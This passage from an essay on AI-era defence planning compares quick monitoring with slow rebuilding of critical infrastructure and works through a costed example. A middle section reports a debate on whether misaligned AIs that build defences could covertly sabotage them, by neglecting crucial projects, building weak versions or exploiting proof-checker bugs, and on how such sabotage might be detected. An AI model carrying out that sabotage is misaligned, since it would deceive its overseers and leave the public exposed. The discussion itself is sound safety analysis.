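Suppose one defense takes four years to build, another takes six months, and the delay lasts four years. If both start a year late, the second will still be ready when more capable attackers arrive, but the first won't. So the slow projects have to start first, even if they don't get most of the money.

The attackers may also arrive suddenly. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, supports restraint on AI development and thinks even a temporary slowdown can help a lot. But he warns of "overhangs", in which progress builds up during the restraint and then reaches a society that hasn't adapted to it. The formula in Ho and colleagues gives a rough size for the jump. If methods have become a thousand times more efficient when a company goes back to its old amount of computation, its model gains *k* ln 1000, or about 1.2 units.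 That is about twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, in one step. Attackers normally improve bit by bit, so a company can update its detector with each new model. It would have no chance to do that here, though a relief valve or a filter would work as before.

Buterin also doubts, on political grounds, that the world can rely on one power watching everybody, because a strong AI could take over the surveillance and use it to attack. Filters in many buildings under many owners give the AI no single system to capture.

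### The case for starting with quick defenses

Many attacks will come before any four-year project is finished. IAPS reports that the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The 20-hour figure may exaggerate the fall because it leaves out flaws disclosed this year that attackers will exploit later, but that is unlikely to account for all of it. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

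Quick defenses also help operators who can't rebuild their systems. A small water utility can't rewrite the program in its pumps, because the manufacturer owns the code and may have gone out of business, but an outside company can still watch the utility's network. IAPS cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial equipment in which only 15% installed patches monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff, and nearly half feared interruptions. These answers show that many sites need help, and that supplying patches faster would do little for them unless somebody else installs the patches.

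Some attacks leave nothing for a barrier to block. A forged message may persuade an employee to make a payment she is authorized to make, or an operator may open a breaker at the wrong moment. Rules can help, such as confirming the request by phone, but somebody often has to notice that something is wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario that Buterin answered, raises the same problem in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agrees that protecting victims is better than hunting attackers where both are possible, but notes that societies catch murderers because they can't put everyone in body armor.

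Speed also has drawbacks. Withers argues that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers, because a few extra crashed machines matter to a hospital but not to a criminal. He also reports that by 2018 up to 94% of newly found malicious programs could change their own code while still doing the same harm. Signature scanners were therefore becoming less effective years before language models could rewrite a program, and security companies moved to other methods. Anyone who funds detection first will have to keep funding its replacements.

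### Could the AI that builds the defenses sabotage them?

Kokotajlo's main objection applies to every plan that uses AI to build defenses. In his scenario, a company trusts AI systems that secretly have goals of their own. He expects these systems would run many impressive defensive projects but neglect the few that could stop them. Nobody would find this suspicious, because experts disagree about which projects matter most. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, adds in the same discussion that the AIs could build poor versions of the crucial projects.

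Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI takeover, suggests that the company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts think of a very good idea that the AI missed, the company has some evidence of sabotage and can train the AI against it. Kokotajlo replies with an analogy. If outside experts listed the ten best ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, he expects OpenAI would be doing few or none of them, yet no consensus would form that the company was evil. Lukas Finnveden answers that a company's whole staff has much more power over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo grants that a company whose staff all distrusted the AI would be in a different position, but he expects the leaders to trust it.

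Thane Ruthenis is more pessimistic. He argues that even if people asked a superintelligence for mathematically verifiable tools, it would design them to exploit errors in the proof checker or to make people misunderstand what the tools do. The bug that an AI agent found in Lean's runtime shows that such errors exist. Still, a saboteur has far fewer opportunities when trying to get past a checker of a few hundred lines than when training a detector. A saboteur needs only one blind spot in a detector, and nobody can list them all, whereas reviewers can read the checker and the specification.

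The objection therefore applies most to AI-built detectors, less to AI-written proofs, and hardly at all to relief valves and respirators, which people can make without AI. A cap also changes the situation Kokotajlo describes, because the AIs working on defenses would be the ones the cap allows, and people are more likely to catch those than later systems. Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology, but he and Davidson still differ on how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI is six months behind would lose. Davidson replies that six months matters little because refitting the world's buildings would take years, and so would an AI takeover.

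### Do defenses ever arrive in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes a simpler objection in that discussion. If defensive AI will always stay ahead of destructive AI, he asks, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots have fed, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He adds that even after Covid-19, governments did not end research that makes germs more dangerous or invest massively in defenses against the next outbreak.

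He is right about much of the record, and even a finished fix can go unused, as one did before WannaCry. But some defenses arrived in time, including the update to the DNA-screening software. NIST also published standards for ciphers that resist quantum computers before anyone had a quantum computer that could break the old ones. In both cases a small group could do most of the early work without waiting for thousands of owners to act.

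Yudkowsky's question is also hardest to answer for defenses that must keep up with each new generation of attackers. If a detector has a 70% chance of being ready for each generation, the chance that it is ready for five in a row is about 17%, whereas a building with clean air has to be ready only once. A delay helps with both kinds of defense, but only if governments use it. Toner admits that if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval, she doesn't like our chances.

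### One budget and two delays

Suppose a government has $150 million to protect 1,000 water utilities and chemical plants. It can pay a company $50,000 a year to patch and monitor a site, starting within months. It can also pay engineers to rebuild a site with mechanical limits and verified software for $1 million, close to the average cost of Idaho National Laboratory's projects. After a year of training, the rebuilding crews finish 50 sites a year.

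Monitoring stops 80% of serious attacks while the cap is in force and 20% of those by the abler attackers who come after it ends. A rebuilt site withstands 95% of attacks in both periods. The $1 million comes from a real program, and the other numbers are invented for the example. The 20% is the same for both delays because training methods are a thousand times more efficient by the end of either one, so the new attackers should be about equally able.

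The table shows how many sites withstand an attack in the first year after the delay ends, if every site faces one.

| Spending | Two-year delay | Six-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| All on patching and monitoring | 200 | 86 |
| All on rebuilding | 48 | 143 |
| $50 million on rebuilding, the rest on monitoring | 181 | 105 |

With a two-year delay, monitoring is easily the better choice. Three years of it, counting the year after the cap, cost $150,000 a site, so the money covers all 1,000 sites, while the crews have finished only 50. With a six-year delay, the government has to pay for seven years of monitoring at $350,000 a site, so the money covers only 429 sites. By then the crews have had time to finish 150, as many as the money allows. A longer delay makes monitoring more expensive compared with the crews' work, because the government pays for monitoring every year and for the crews' work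 only once.

Rebuilding and monitoring are equally good at a delay of about 3.7 years, which corresponds to a *g* of about 6.5. Rebuilding is slightly better at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6, while monitoring is better at their higher figure of 9. A government can't know today whether *g* is above or below 6.5. Splitting the money is never the best choice in this example, but it avoids the worst result in both cases.

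Three changes to the assumptions would move the line:

- If monitoring still stopped a third of attacks by the abler attackers, it would match rebuilding even after six years. Nobody has measured this number, and it may be the most useful one to find out early in a delay.
- If more than about 3.5% of sites faced a serious attack each year under the cap, monitoring would prevent more losses overall in the six-year case, because it protects more sites while the cap lasts.
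- After a two-year delay, rebuilding overtakes monitoring if the count continues. The monitoring money runs out after one year, while the crews go on to 100 sites and then 150. Over three years, the rebuilt sites withstand 285 attacks, compared with 200. Monitoring first is then the right choice only if the losses of the first year are too great to recover from, if the crews couldn't work during the attacks, or if somebody renews the monitoring.

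The length of the delay changes the ranking less in biology. At a dollar each, $150 million would buy 150 million respirators, or 30 for each of five million essential workers, and they would be ready after either delay. DNA screening costs the government little, since suppliers pay for most of it, and two years are enough to put it in place. A clean air program, like the rebuilding crews, helps mainly if the delay is long enough for it to reach most of the places where people meet. In two years it might reach only some hospitals and schools.
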